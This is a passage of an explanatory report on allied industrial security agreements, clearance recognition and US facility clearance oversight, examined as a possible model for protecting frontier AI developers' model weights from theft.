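# Allied industrial security agreements and clearance recognition as a model for securing AI developers

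## Trusting a foreign company with a state's secrets

Industrial security is the set of rules a government uses to let companies work with its secrets and to check that they protect them. Allied states extend these rules across borders by signing security agreements, in which each promises to protect the other's classified information. They also accept each other's clearances, which are official findings that a company or person can hold such information up to a stated level. A defence ministry can then give secret work to a foreign company it has never inspected. The practice developed around defence contracts in the early Cold War. It has some bearing on artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that train the most capable models hold files that governments besides their own want protected from theft.

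In a hypothetical case, the Dutch Ministry of Defence wants a radar part, the best maker is a company in Ohio, and the drawings are classified SECRET. If the company were in the Netherlands, the ministry would send its own inspectors. *Considering a Dutch Ministry of Defense tender*, a guide for bidders by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes how the industrial security office of the Dutch Defence Intelligence and Security Service examines a company's security organisation, physical measures and digital controls, and carries out a full inspection before the ministry awards a classified contract. That office has no such power in Ohio. The US government clears and inspects plants on US soil, and a Dutch official who wants to see classified work in one of them needs US approval before the visit. According to the guide, the Dutch side may use a clearance certificate from a foreign company's national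 authority in place of its own inspection.

### What makes the drawings secret

The two defence departments agreed the terms for such contracts in a 2006 security arrangement. The text is in *Memorandum van overeenstemming tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Staten*, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publications service. The arrangement defines classified information as official information that a government has found to need protection against unauthorised disclosure, in the interests of national security, and has designated accordingly. The information can take any form, including letters, maps, typewriter ribbons, diskettes and "any other form of recorded information". Machines and models also count if someone could derive information from them.

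US law is stricter about how information gets this status. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be owned by the US government, produced by or for it, or under its control. It must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence sources, and scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. Information from foreign governments is one of the eight categories, and the order presumes that its unauthorised disclosure causes such damage. The Dutch drawings can therefore be protected in Ohio without US officials having to establish why they matter to the Netherlands.

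Most Western states sort classified information into four levels. The United States has three, and defines each by the harm disclosure could cause.

| Level | Harm from disclosure, in the US definition | Dutch marking |
|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to national security | STG. ZEER GEHEIM |
| SECRET | Serious damage | STG. GEHEIM |
| CONFIDENTIAL | Damage | STG. CONFIDENTIEEL |
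| RESTRICTED | No such level in the United States | DEPARTEMENTAAL-VERTROUWELIJK |

The bottom row is a nuisance in practice because a Dutch document can carry a marking that has no counterpart in US rules. Under the 2006 arrangement, US offices treat such a document as unclassified but exempt from public release. A US company needs no clearance to work with it, and can keep it in a locked container and send it across the country by first-class mail in a single cover. The rules are much stricter from CONFIDENTIAL upward. The information normally travels through government channels, such as a diplomatic courier, and both the company and every person who sees the information must hold a clearance. These stricter rules apply to the radar drawings, which are SECRET.

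A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read classified information. The reader must also have a need to know, which the arrangement defines as meaning that someone who lawfully holds the information has determined that the reader requires it for an authorised government purpose. An engineer at the Ohio plant may hold a SECRET clearance for a different project and still have no need to see the Dutch drawings. The rule also covers visitors, and the host site must keep them away from rooms and papers unrelated to their visit.

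### Who answers for the plant

The Dutch ministry is called the originator because it created the information, and it keeps the right to decide who else may receive it. The company in Ohio is called the contractor. Two kinds of government body act between them. A national security authority is responsible to other states for protecting their classified information, and a designated security authority applies the industrial security rules to companies. Some states give both jobs to one body, and titles vary so much that it is safer to identify an office by its function. In the 2006 arrangement, the head of the Dutch Defence Intelligence and Security Service is the designated authority, and the service supervises Dutch companies. On the US side, a Pentagon office for international security programmes oversees policy, while the Defense Security Service (since renamed the Defense Counterintelligence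 and Security Agency) deals with the plants.

The ministry relies on the US government to vouch for the company and supervise it. The ministry asks the US office for a written assurance about the company. If the plant already holds a clearance at the right level, the office certifies that it does and that suitable safeguards are in place, and undertakes to monitor and enforce the company's compliance. The ministry writes a security clause into the contract and sends the office a copy, so the office knows what to supervise. The drawings go through government channels. US inspectors then review the plant periodically, at US expense. If a drawing disappears, the company reports the loss to the US authorities, who must tell the Dutch at once and investigate.

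This division of labour is much older than the arrangement. On 18 August 1960 the US State Department proposed to the Dutch embassy in Washington that the two countries protect all the classified information they exchanged by the principles NATO members already applied to information under the alliance's security agreement. The embassy accepted the same day. The American note was marked CONFIDENTIAL, and the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, printed it decades later in *Briefwisseling houdende een verdrag tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (2017). Under the agreement's annex, the government of the country where the work takes place administers security for the contract, using the standards it applies to contracts involving its own information of the same level. The Dutch drawings therefore get the same treatment that American SECRET drawings would get in the same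 plant.

The ministry no longer has to judge the security of the plant in Ohio itself, but it does have to judge whether the US office can do so reliably. From The Hague, it can't tell a well-guarded plant from a badly guarded one that the US office has misjudged. The two governments partly addressed this in 1981, when they amended the agreement so that each could send security experts to the other. The amendment, as published in Tractatenblad, provides for periodic visits, when mutually convenient, to discuss procedures and facilities with the other side's security authorities. The host government must help the experts find out whether their information is adequately protected. This is much weaker than a right to inspect a plant unannounced. But the drawings belong to the ministry, so it can decline to send them if it comes to doubt the American assurance.

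### Model weights, and why an ally might care about them

Current AI models consist largely of numbers, which are adjusted during training on enormous quantities of data until the model performs well. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, calls all the parameters a model learns this way its weights, and defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models when it is developed. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

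The weights of a frontier model may take up terabytes of storage, but they are still a file, and a copy works as well as the original. RAND compared what it takes to reproduce a model with what it takes to use stolen weights. Reproducing OpenAI's GPT-4 from scratch would have required the training data, the algorithms and a great deal of computing power. Training it reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone with a copy of the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them. These figures are for 2023 models and are out of date, but the gap between the cost of making a model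 and the cost of running a stolen one matters more than the exact amounts.

Stolen model weights are only partly comparable to stolen radar drawings. A spy who photographs the drawings still needs the materials, machines and skilled people to make the part, whereas a thief who copies the weights has the finished product. A developer that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's computers. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

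Frontier developers have other secrets worth stealing besides model weights. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, says in remarks published in Mint's *AI national security threat* that an outsider can learn a lot from what a company is working on and who its partners are, without taking a model. Recent cases fit her description. In early October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The conviction of a former Google engineer in January concerned thousands of pages of AI trade secrets. There is still a practical reason to protect the weights first, because many researchers and engineers have to know a model's architecture to do their work, whereas RAND found that most uses of the weights do not require being able to read them in full. A rule like need to know could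 therefore restrict access to weights more than access to most of what a developer holds, and RAND's urgent measures include cutting the number of people with access to the weights.

Developers have a commercial reason to protect what they paid for, but it may not be strong enough, because they would not bear all the harm from a theft. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to approved security partners, on the ground that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the Firefox browser. Across about 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws that the software's makers had not known about, in every major operating system and browser, and it wrote working attacks on its own.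 Dutch ministries and hospitals run the same operating systems and browsers as American ones. If a hostile intelligence service copied the weights of such a model, the Netherlands would be exposed along with the United States, yet Dutch inspectors have no right to enter Anthropic's offices.

*AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, a column in Business Standard, gives an Indian view of US restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department had reportedly told the company to cut off non-US citizens from both. After negotiations, it lifted the controls on Fable 5, while Mythos 5 stayed with selected partners. The column describes Washington as assuming that the laboratories would comply, that the technology would not leak and that nobody would copy it, and calls these "fairly stringent assumptions". Under such restrictions,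 other countries may have no access to a model and still suffer if someone steals it.

There are reasons to discount all this somewhat. The same column warns that outsiders know very little about what these models can do, and that there has been a good deal of exaggeration about Mythos. RAND acknowledged a lively debate about how much security different models need, if any. Some developers also publish their models' weights and, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes, they then lose control of them. Guarding the developer's copy is pointless when anyone can download the same file. An ally therefore has an interest in securing only models that a developer keeps to itself and that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. There may be few such models, but Mythos suggests there is probably at least one.

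An ally might want the US government to assure it that the companies holding the models on that list meet a known standard, and to promise to keep checking, as it does for the Dutch ministry with the plant in Ohio. Much of the system needed for this exists, but states built it to protect secrets that a government gives to a company. In the Dutch case, the ministry made the drawings, classified them and sent them out on its own terms. Those terms also cover new documents that the contractor produces from the drawings, because the 2006 arrangement includes classified information that a company generates under the contract.

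An AI company usually trains a model for its own business and owns the resulting weights. The weights file would easily count as a document under the arrangement's broad definition. It is much less clear that the file is "official" information, or that it belongs to the US government, comes from work by or for it, or is under its control, as the US order requires. No ministry originated the weights or has a contract to which it could add a security clause. The Dutch can keep their drawings in The Hague if they doubt the plant in Ohio, but they cannot withhold weights that a company in California trained for itself.

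## What security agreements between states promise

The American office vouches for the plant in Ohio because the United States has promised the Netherlands that it will protect Dutch secrets. NATO members make such promises in a single agreement that binds them all, and many pairs of governments also have their own, similar agreements. The promises are short, and most of the practical detail is in annexes and rules that officials write under the agreements and revise far more often.

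### The NATO agreement

The NATO Agreement for the Security of Information dates from 1997 and is the first enclosure of the alliance's security policy. Under Article 1, each member must protect marked classified information, keep its original classification, and use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty. No member may release the information outside the alliance without the originator's consent.

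The duty to protect information under these agreements depends on its classification marking. An official in Lisbon who receives a document stamped NATO SECRET must protect it without having to work out why it is sensitive or agree that it is. A file that no government has marked, such as the weights of a commercially trained AI model, therefore normally falls outside the agreement.

Article 2 requires each member to set up a national security authority and to apply standards that give a common degree of protection across the alliance. Under Article 3, members clear the people who will handle the information and help each other with the vetting. If a Belgian official has spent ten years in Canada, for example, only the Canadian authorities can easily look into that part of her life.

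Under an older set of rules, the 1974 version of NATO's *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, each member cleared its own nationals for anything at CONFIDENTIAL or above, whether they served at home or at a NATO headquarters, and sent the headquarters a certificate. If the member later learned something worrying about one of them, it could pass the information on, as far as its own national security allowed. Or it could withdraw the clearance and tell the headquarters that it had done so, in which case NATO might lose an official without learning why.

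A member that contributes a document to NATO gives up some control over who reads it. Under the 1974 rules, the information remained the originator's property, and normally only the originator could release it outside the alliance. Inside the alliance, however, anyone with a need to know could receive it, and nobody had to ask the originator first. A government that wants to share a secret with only two allies would do better to use bilateral agreements.

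Members can leave the 1997 agreement on one year's notice under Article 9, but they remain bound by the duties they have already taken on. Otherwise a state could leave and then pass on everything it had received.

The principles are much older than this text. The American note of 1960 to the Dutch embassy, printed in Tractatenblad, refers to a security agreement that the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approved in January 1950, and to minimum standards it approved in March 1955. NATO's 1952 rules, numbered D.C. 2/7, already required each country to establish an authority responsible for NATO security on its territory. By 1974 the rules had a second volume for industry alone, NATO's *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1974), with sections on contracts, clearances, transport and visits.

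Turning the principles into a treaty that each member had to ratify took a long time. According to a US list of the parties, *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security* (2007), the treaty entered into force in August 1998, once the United States and Canada had accepted it. The United Kingdom followed in 2003 and Spain in 2007. Iceland and Italy had signed, but the list showed no ratification by either as of August 2007.

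The detailed rules change more often than the agreement itself. The present set dates from June 2002. NATO's *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2015) is an amendment that replaced the entire enclosure on industrial security, and NATO revised the whole set in 2020. The Council approved the 2015 amendment under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a member objects before a deadline. So a state that ratifies the agreement promises to meet a common standard that can change later without another ratification. This is probably the only workable arrangement, given how quickly the technology for storing and stealing information changes.

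### General agreements, industrial annexes and single projects

Bilateral security agreements come in layers. Industrial Security Letter's *International Issues*, mid-1990s guidance for US defence contractors, describes the American version. The top layer is a General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), which contains the basic promises. Some of these agreements omit the word "military" and are abbreviated GSOIA. The United States had more than 50 general security agreements at the time. With some partners it had also negotiated an annex on information entrusted to industry, which covers matters such as contracts and plant inspections.

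Below these, agreements for particular programmes, such as the joint production of a weapon, either refer back to the general agreement and its annex or repeat substantially the same security terms. A large joint programme may also have a project security instruction, which collects the project's handling rules in a single document.

The United Kingdom and the United States have all the main layers of security agreement. In 2002 they agreed to research ways of detecting chemical and biological weapons, and the UK Government published the text as *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2005). The agreement's article on classified information contains hardly any security rules of its own. It refers to the two countries' general agreement of 14 April 1961 and the Industrial Security Annex of 18 April 1984, both as amended, and leaves further handling rules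 to the arrangements for each activity.

| Layer | Netherlands and United States | United Kingdom and United States |
|---|---|---|
| General agreement | Exchange of notes, 1960, amended 1981 | General Security of Information Agreement, 1961 |
| Industrial rules | Procedures of 1982, replaced in 2006 | Industrial Security Annex, 1984 |
| Single project or contract | Security clause and classification guidance in each contract | For example, the 2002 agreement on weapons detection |

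The Dutch industrial rules of 2006 appear to still be in force. The entry in the Dutch treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations between the Minister of Defence* (2006), gives no termination date.

These layers set out how the recipient must treat a secret if the owner decides to send it, but they don't oblige any government to share one. In the American system, according to the Industrial Security Letter, officials must first authorise the export, based partly on the other government's assurance that it will protect the information. Moving the documents requires separate approvals.

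The two governments also excluded some kinds of secrets. The 1960 exchange does not apply to information that may need a special agreement, such as atomic energy information that the United States designates as Restricted Data. The 1982 industrial procedures, as printed by Officiële Bekendmakingen, excluded cryptographic information. The 1981 amendment on expert visits and the investigation of losses covers only classified *military* information, so it is narrower than the agreement it amended. An ally hoping to use such an agreement for a civilian technology like AI would have to check each clause for similar limits.

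Outsiders have sometimes had trouble finding out what their governments had promised. The 1960 exchange took effect on the day of the reply, but Tractatenblad did not publish it until 2017, with a notice that it still needed the Dutch parliament's approval. Individual contracts can be even harder to find out about. The Industrial Security Letter warned American companies that some foreign governments classify even the existence of a contract.

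### The same protection under different rules

The central promise in the 1960 exchange is that the recipient will give information "substantially the same degree of protection" as the releasing government gave it. The notes never define the phrase, but under the annex the host government applies its own standards, so it can't mean identical rules. An American plant could keep a Dutch SECRET drawing in a safe built to an American specification and show it to an engineer vetted by the US government under its own procedures, as long as the drawing was about as secure as it would have been in the Netherlands.

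The exchange can therefore be judged by two standards, the sender's level of protection and the host's own practice. The choice does not matter as long as both countries treat SECRET documents alike, but by the mid-1990s the United States had relaxed its record-keeping for them while other governments and NATO had not. The Industrial Security Letter concluded that American companies had to give foreign documents a greater degree of control, so a plant had to keep closer track of an ally's SECRET documents than of American ones.

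Later wording ties protection more closely to the sender's standard. The 1982 procedures kept the phrase "substantially the same" and added that each side would use the standards that governed its own classified contracts. The 2006 arrangement, as printed by Officiële Bekendmakingen, requires protection "at least equivalent" to the sender's. That is a firmer minimum on paper, but it is hard to know whether it changed anything inside a plant, since each country still clears and inspects companies under its own regulations.

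The two sides can also renegotiate what counts as equivalent. Under the 1982 procedures, an American company needed a CONFIDENTIAL clearance to receive Dutch documents at the lowest classification level, which has no American counterpart, and had to post them in two covers. The 2006 arrangement dropped both requirements. Neither text gives a reason for the change. The later treatment is arguably weaker, but the Dutch government agreed to it.

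NATO sets a "common degree of protection" by writing one standard and asking all its members to meet it, because dozens of members can't easily learn how each of the others protects its files. Two governments can instead compare their rules directly and write down the exceptions. Both methods need a standard to compare against. If a government has no rules for protecting a certain kind of file, its promise to treat an ally's files as well as its own gives those files little protection.

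### What the originator still controls

Under the 2006 arrangement, the recipient may use information only for the purposes the sender states and within any limits it sets. The recipient needs the sender's prior written consent to pass anything at CONFIDENTIAL or above to an international organisation or a citizen of a third country. Lawyers and officials call this originator control.

The citizenship rule also covers third-country nationals who live permanently in the United States, according to the Industrial Security Letter. A Canadian engineer with permanent residence could work at the Ohio plant for twenty years and still need Dutch consent to see the drawings. Yet the plant may pass the same drawings to another cleared American company as a subcontractor, unless the contract specifically forbids it. The Dutch ministry therefore controls the nationality of the people who see its secrets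 more tightly than it controls which American companies hold them.

The agreements also protect private owners' rights. The 1960 exchange obliges the recipient to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets in the information. The 2006 arrangement goes further and gives no authority to release or use information in which someone holds intellectual property rights unless the owner has specifically agreed in writing. Two governments could not use this arrangement to pass a developer's model weights between them without the developer's permission.

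### Who carries the risk

Once the drawings leave The Hague, the Dutch ministry no longer physically controls them, but a thief who copied them in Ohio would still harm the Netherlands. The US government takes on the duty to protect them. That duty covers everything within US territory and extends to people who carry the information on authorised visits abroad.

This is also why classified papers normally travel through government channels even when both the sender and the recipient are companies. The Industrial Security Letter explains that governments remain "ultimately responsible" to each other for the information, so they need a record of when responsibility passed from one to the other. A private courier's receipt would show only that a parcel had moved between two firms.

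The company in Ohio is not a party to any of these agreements, but it comes under them indirectly through American security rules and the security clause in its contract. The clause, set out in an appendix to the 2006 arrangement, forbids the company to use the information outside the contract and requires it to put similar terms in its subcontracts. When the work is finished, the company must destroy the material, or return it if the Dutch government asks. If the company suspects a leak, the clause requires it to tell only the US authorities, not the Dutch customer.

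For security purposes, the company answers to the US government. If the Dutch doubt its clearance, they can ask the American side to review it, but they have to give a reason, and the American side decides what to do and reports the result. As a customer, the ministry may still have an ordinary contract claim against a supplier that ignores the terms, but the arrangement doesn't settle whether it does.

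The customer carries one risk, which is that the ministry may raise the classification after signing. If this makes the work slower or more expensive, the two sides must adjust the price or the delivery schedule.

### When a government breaks its promise

If the drawings disappear because American inspectors overlooked an obvious weakness, the US government must alert the Dutch, investigate, and report what it found and how it will prevent a repetition. Under the 1982 procedures, once the investigation was over, the Dutch authority would also release its American counterpart from "further accountability for the lost information", according to the circumstances of the case. Until then, the American authority remained accountable. The 2006 text omits this step.

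Neither the 1960 exchange nor the 2006 arrangement sets a penalty for breaking it. The 2006 arrangement expressly creates no rights or obligations under international law, and both defence departments undertook not to enforce it in any domestic, third-party or international court. They settle disputes by talking to each other. The 1960 exchange is a treaty and has no such disclaimer, so the Dutch could in principle accuse the United States of breaking it, but it provides no procedure for doing so. They would also struggle to prove a breach, because the United States promised a degree of protection, and a determined spy can defeat good protection. A theft alone therefore does not show that anyone broke the agreement.

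The British and American governments made similar choices in their 2002 agreement on weapons detection. They ruled out any national or international tribunal for disputes about the agreement and, subject to their own laws, gave up claims against each other for property damage arising from joint operations. However, an annex lets them send intellectual property disputes to binding arbitration if both agree. The UK Government text does not include a reason for this difference. One possible reason is that a government that took a leak to arbitration would probably have to show the arbitrators some of the secret and explain how it had been guarded.

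The wronged state's main remedy is to stop sharing. Either side can end the 2002 agreement or the 2006 arrangement on six months' notice, though the duty to protect anything already shared continues. The threat to stop sharing has some deterrent effect because the recipient usually wants more secrets. But stopping doesn't undo the loss of a secret, and it would hurt a government that depends on the other's weapons or intelligence. Withholding one sensitive document is easier than ending an agreement and requires no announcement.

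Private owners are better placed than governments to claim compensation when information is leaked or misused. The preamble to a US–Dutch instrument in Tractatenblad (2018) concerns proprietary technical information communicated for defence purposes. If the recipient state, or anyone it passed the information to, discloses or uses it without authority, that state must compensate owners who suffer damage. An AI developer that supplied its weights to an allied defence ministry might be able to claim under a rule like this if they leaked, but an ally whose hospitals were attacked using the stolen model could not, because it never owned the weights.

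## How a government clears a company

When the Dutch ministry asks whether the company in Ohio can be trusted with SECRET drawings, the American office checks whether the company has a facility clearance. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for companies that receive classified information from the US government or a foreign one. It defines a facility clearance as an administrative determination that, from a security viewpoint, a company is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

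DCSA may grant a "facility" clearance to a whole corporation, a subsidiary or a single site, and it assesses parents and subsidiaries separately. A company's headquarters must hold a clearance at least as high as that of any of its branches. A clearance for one site does not automatically cover another, so the Dutch ministry has to ask about the particular plant that will do the work.

### Four separate permissions

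A company's clearance does not cover its employees. To see classified information, each engineer must have a personnel clearance and a need to know, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement under the Code of Federal Regulations. The company cannot give an employee access above its own clearance level, even if the employee holds a higher clearance from an earlier job.

A cleared company needs separate approval from DCSA to keep classified documents on its premises, which DCSA gives after judging whether the site can protect them. Many companies never need this approval because their staff read classified papers only in government offices or at another contractor's plant. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, and its officials told GAO that about 8,000 worked this way. So most cleared facilities probably hold no classified material.

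A company needs a further approval, usually called accreditation or authorisation, before it can process classified information on a computer system. It appoints a manager for the system's security and sends DCSA a description of the controls that protect the system. DCSA's specialists review the description, and an official decides whether to approve the system. A plant may therefore be allowed to keep SECRET drawings in a safe but not to open the same drawings on any of its computers. For assets like model weights, which are useful only on a computer, this approval would matter more than approval for physical storage.

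A company can also use another organization's approved system. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, the American government and industry committee on these rules, a speaker described an arrangement that lets small contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a service provider's systems (NISPPAC, 2026). They avoid the cost of building their own secure facilities, but an ally would then need to know about the provider's security as well as the contractor's.

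### Getting a clearance

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. It needs a sponsor, which can be a government contracting office or another company that already holds a clearance. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if companies have to see secrets to prepare their bids. The need for access can come from a foreign government, so the Dutch radar contract could justify clearing a plant that has never worked for the Pentagon.

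Under the sponsorship rule, even a careful company can't get a clearance just to show that its security is good. The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids companies to use their clearances in advertising and lets DCSA end a clearance when the company no longer needs access to secrets.

Once it has a sponsor, the company must show that it exists under US law, is located in the United States or its territories, and has a record of integrity and lawful conduct. It fills in a questionnaire about its foreign owners, lenders and other foreign ties. It must also have enough cleared staff to run its security programme. DCSA can refuse any company it considers an unacceptable risk to national security.

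DCSA then looks at the people in charge. Every cleared company must fill three posts:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the site and remains accountable for its security. This person cannot pass that accountability down to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer directs the protective measures from day to day.
- The insider threat official runs a programme to spot employees who might misuse their access.

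One employee may hold more than one of these posts. All three officials need personnel clearances at the same level as the company's clearance, and except in unusual cases they must be US citizens.

Directors and large shareholders may also be able to influence classified work. DCSA can require them to obtain clearances, or let the board formally exclude them by resolving that they will have no access to the company's classified information and cannot adversely affect how it performs classified contracts. A cleared company can therefore have uncleared directors if DCSA accepts that the exclusion will work in practice.

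DCSA may grant an interim clearance while it completes its investigations. A company's wait depends partly on how quickly the government vets its managers. At NISPPAC's March 2026 meeting, an industry representative complained that personnel clearance decisions were taking longer and asked DCSA to explain why.

### NATO's minimum

Other allies have their own procedures, but NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) sets a minimum for all members. It requires each member's security authorities to have the means to make their requirements binding on contractors, and the right to inspect and approve what the contractors do. The state must meet this condition before any company is assessed, since a government without the legal power to enter a private plant would have little basis for vouching for it.

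Like the Dutch-American arrangement, the directive requires a facility clearance only for CONFIDENTIAL and above, although some members' own laws also require one for NATO RESTRICTED. Before releasing anything classified CONFIDENTIAL or above, the customer must check the clearance with the authority in the company's country.

NATO also tries to keep the clearance requirement from shutting out new companies. A company without a clearance can bid if it does not have to hold or produce classified information at its own site during the competition. If the company wins, the customer requests a clearance for it and must wait for that clearance before awarding the contract. Losing bidders have 15 working days to return any classified papers they received.

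### Keeping a clearance and losing it

A US clearance has no expiry date, but the company must train its cleared employees and inspect its own security at least once a year. The senior management official then certifies to DCSA in writing that the company has carried out the inspection and corrected any problems it found.

The company must also report actual or possible espionage to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). It must report to DCSA suspicious approaches to cleared employees, changes of ownership, and anything that casts doubt on an employee's reliability. Reports about an employee's reliability could easily lead to lawsuits, so the Code of Federal Regulations cites a 1967 court decision that protects companies from defamation claims over reports they were required to make. Under the Code, companies must not report rumours.

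If a classified drawing goes missing, the company starts an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms an actual or suspected loss, the company sends DCSA an initial report and later a final one, which names the people primarily responsible and describes what the company has done to prevent another loss. Defence contractors must report attacks on their approved classified computer systems at once, and include a sample of the malicious software if they have isolated it.

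DCSA checks all this through periodic security reviews. It normally gives the company notice, but it may arrive unannounced and can examine every area and container under the company's control. Inspectors rate how well the company protects classified information and give it a deadline for fixing any weaknesses. The highest rating, "superior", appears to be fairly hard to earn. A facility needs at least two in a row before an inspector can nominate it for an annual award, and DCSA gave the 2025 award to 15 of about 12,500 facilities.

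When a review goes badly, or the company's circumstances change, DCSA can invalidate the clearance. The company then cannot bid for new classified work, but it can continue existing contracts if the customer agrees. This gives the company time to correct the problem and avoids cutting off a customer who may have no other supplier. If the company proves unable or unwilling to protect classified information, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must give up all the classified material it holds.

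### Foreign owners

If a Dutch group bought the company in Ohio, the US government would ask whether the new owner could get access to American secrets or disrupt classified work. American officials call this problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It exists whenever a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could lead to either outcome, even if that interest has never used the power.

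DCSA weighs several factors together, including the record of espionage against US targets, the sensitivity of the information, and whether a foreign government owns part of the company. It also considers any security agreements with the owner's country, so a Dutch buyer would probably have an easier time than a buyer from a country without one. A company may also have to end a foreign loan or reduce its dependence on foreign income. The same questions would arise for an AI developer with foreign backers.

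For foreign shareholdings, the Code of Federal Regulations sets out remedies that become stricter as the owner's power grows.

| Remedy | Foreign owner's position | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director, and no other right to a board seat | The board certifies every year that the owner remains shut out of classified information |
| Security control agreement | A right to board representation, but no effective control | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
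| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | The owner keeps a voice on the board but cannot hold a majority of seats |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Ownership, with the votes in other hands | Cleared US citizens exercise the owner's votes independently |

The last two differ mainly in what the owner gives up. Under a special security agreement, the Dutch group could still help run the business. Under a proxy agreement, it would give its votes to American proxy holders, and under a voting trust it would also transfer legal title to its shares. The proxy holders or trustees must live in the United States and have no prior involvement with the company or its owner. They make the management decisions, though the owner may keep a veto over a few major ones, such as selling the company or filing for bankruptcy.

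A foreign owner that gives up more control over its American subsidiary leaves it freer to do classified work. A subsidiary under a proxy agreement or voting trust can compete for any classified contract. One under a special security agreement generally needs an additional finding that its access serves the national interest before it can see the most sensitive information, including TOP SECRET, cryptographic and nuclear weapons information.

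Companies under the three stricter kinds of arrangement must also set up a security committee of the board, which reports to DCSA each year. They write plans to control what foreign staff and visitors can see and to separate their networks and email from the parent's. A company generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent. These measures make it harder for the parent to obtain secrets through ordinary business contact, but they depend heavily on directors and employees enforcing them against the company's owners.

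Even if the Dutch group refused all these measures, the Netherlands could still sponsor the group's American subsidiary for a limited clearance covering a single contract and only Dutch classified information. The United States would have less reason to object, because the secrets at risk would not be American.

A company's ownership can change faster than the government updates its records. Industry representatives told GAO that getting a reported change, such as a new owner, approved in DCSA's computer system could take a year, and that the system accepted only one change at a time. A company that reported a foreign investment promptly may therefore still be waiting for officials to finish processing it.

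### How often inspectors come

Under Pentagon policy, DCSA should generally review a facility every 12 months if it holds classified material or operates under a FOCI arrangement, and every 18 months otherwise. DCSA can adjust these intervals according to risk, but it has fallen far short of the schedule.

The shortfall dates back to at least 2004, when GAO's *Industrial Security* found that the Defense Security Service, as DCSA was then called, could not give other government agencies adequate assurances about its oversight of more than 11,000 contractor facilities. In 2018 GAO reported that the service had been unable to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016.

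The COVID-19 pandemic then brought reviews almost to a halt. In fiscal year 2021, DCSA relied on remote monitoring instead and completed only 49 reviews. It completed 2,775 in 2022, 3,618 in 2023, 4,692 in 2024 and 4,634 in 2025. There are more than 12,500 facilities, so the 2025 figure amounts to about 37 percent of them, or one review per facility every 2.7 years on average. This somewhat overstates the shortfall, because some facilities are due for review only every 18 months. But GAO counted required inspections and found that DCSA carries out less than 40 percent of them.

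Individual sites can also differ widely from the average. DCSA prioritizes facilities that work on critical technologies, so it might inspect a plant making an advanced radar part fairly often, while others wait much longer. The main risks listed in DCSA's guidance for 2024 included SECRET facilities that had gone more than three years without a review and FOCI facilities that had gone more than 18 months.

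Late reviews seem to make security worse. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review was late, they found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities. The figure supports the agency's requests for more staff, which is a reason for caution, and it doesn't prove that the delays caused the vulnerabilities. Still, staff in 10 of the 12 focus groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional offices independently described long gaps between reviews as a risk.

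A shortage of money and staff explains much of the backlog. In fiscal year 2025 DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security, 329 of them in the field, and spent $163 million on it. It has been spending $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting individuals. In 2023, when it had 294 field staff for industrial security, it recommended adding 436 inspectors, computer specialists and supervisors over several years. The Pentagon office that oversees DCSA did not adopt the proposal and told GAO that DCSA had not supplied the data to justify it.

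That office has since considered changing how often reviews are due, but had not decided as of January 2026. Longer intervals would bring DCSA closer to its target without any more inspections, so an ally that relied on the percentage of required reviews completed could mistake a change of policy for an improvement in security.

DCSA is also doing more remote reviews of facilities that hold no classified material. It planned between 800 and 1,200 for fiscal year 2026, up from 100 the year before. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but participants in eight of GAO's focus groups considered in-person visits critical for finding breaches of the rules. One said visits turned up 90 percent of the problems. Some were also sceptical of companies' annual self-inspections, which they described as "pencil whipped", meaning that someone had ticked the boxes without doing the work.

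Most of the problems inspectors find are routine. In September 2025, DCSA had 1,032 open vulnerabilities on record. Failures of procedure, training, access decisions and reporting made up about 71 percent of them, and weaknesses in computer security about 11 percent. DCSA also recorded 815 security violations during the fiscal year, many of which involved classified information on an unclassified system. Companies themselves reported most of the violations. With so few reviews, nobody can tell from these totals how many violations went unnoticed.

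### What a clearance tells an ally

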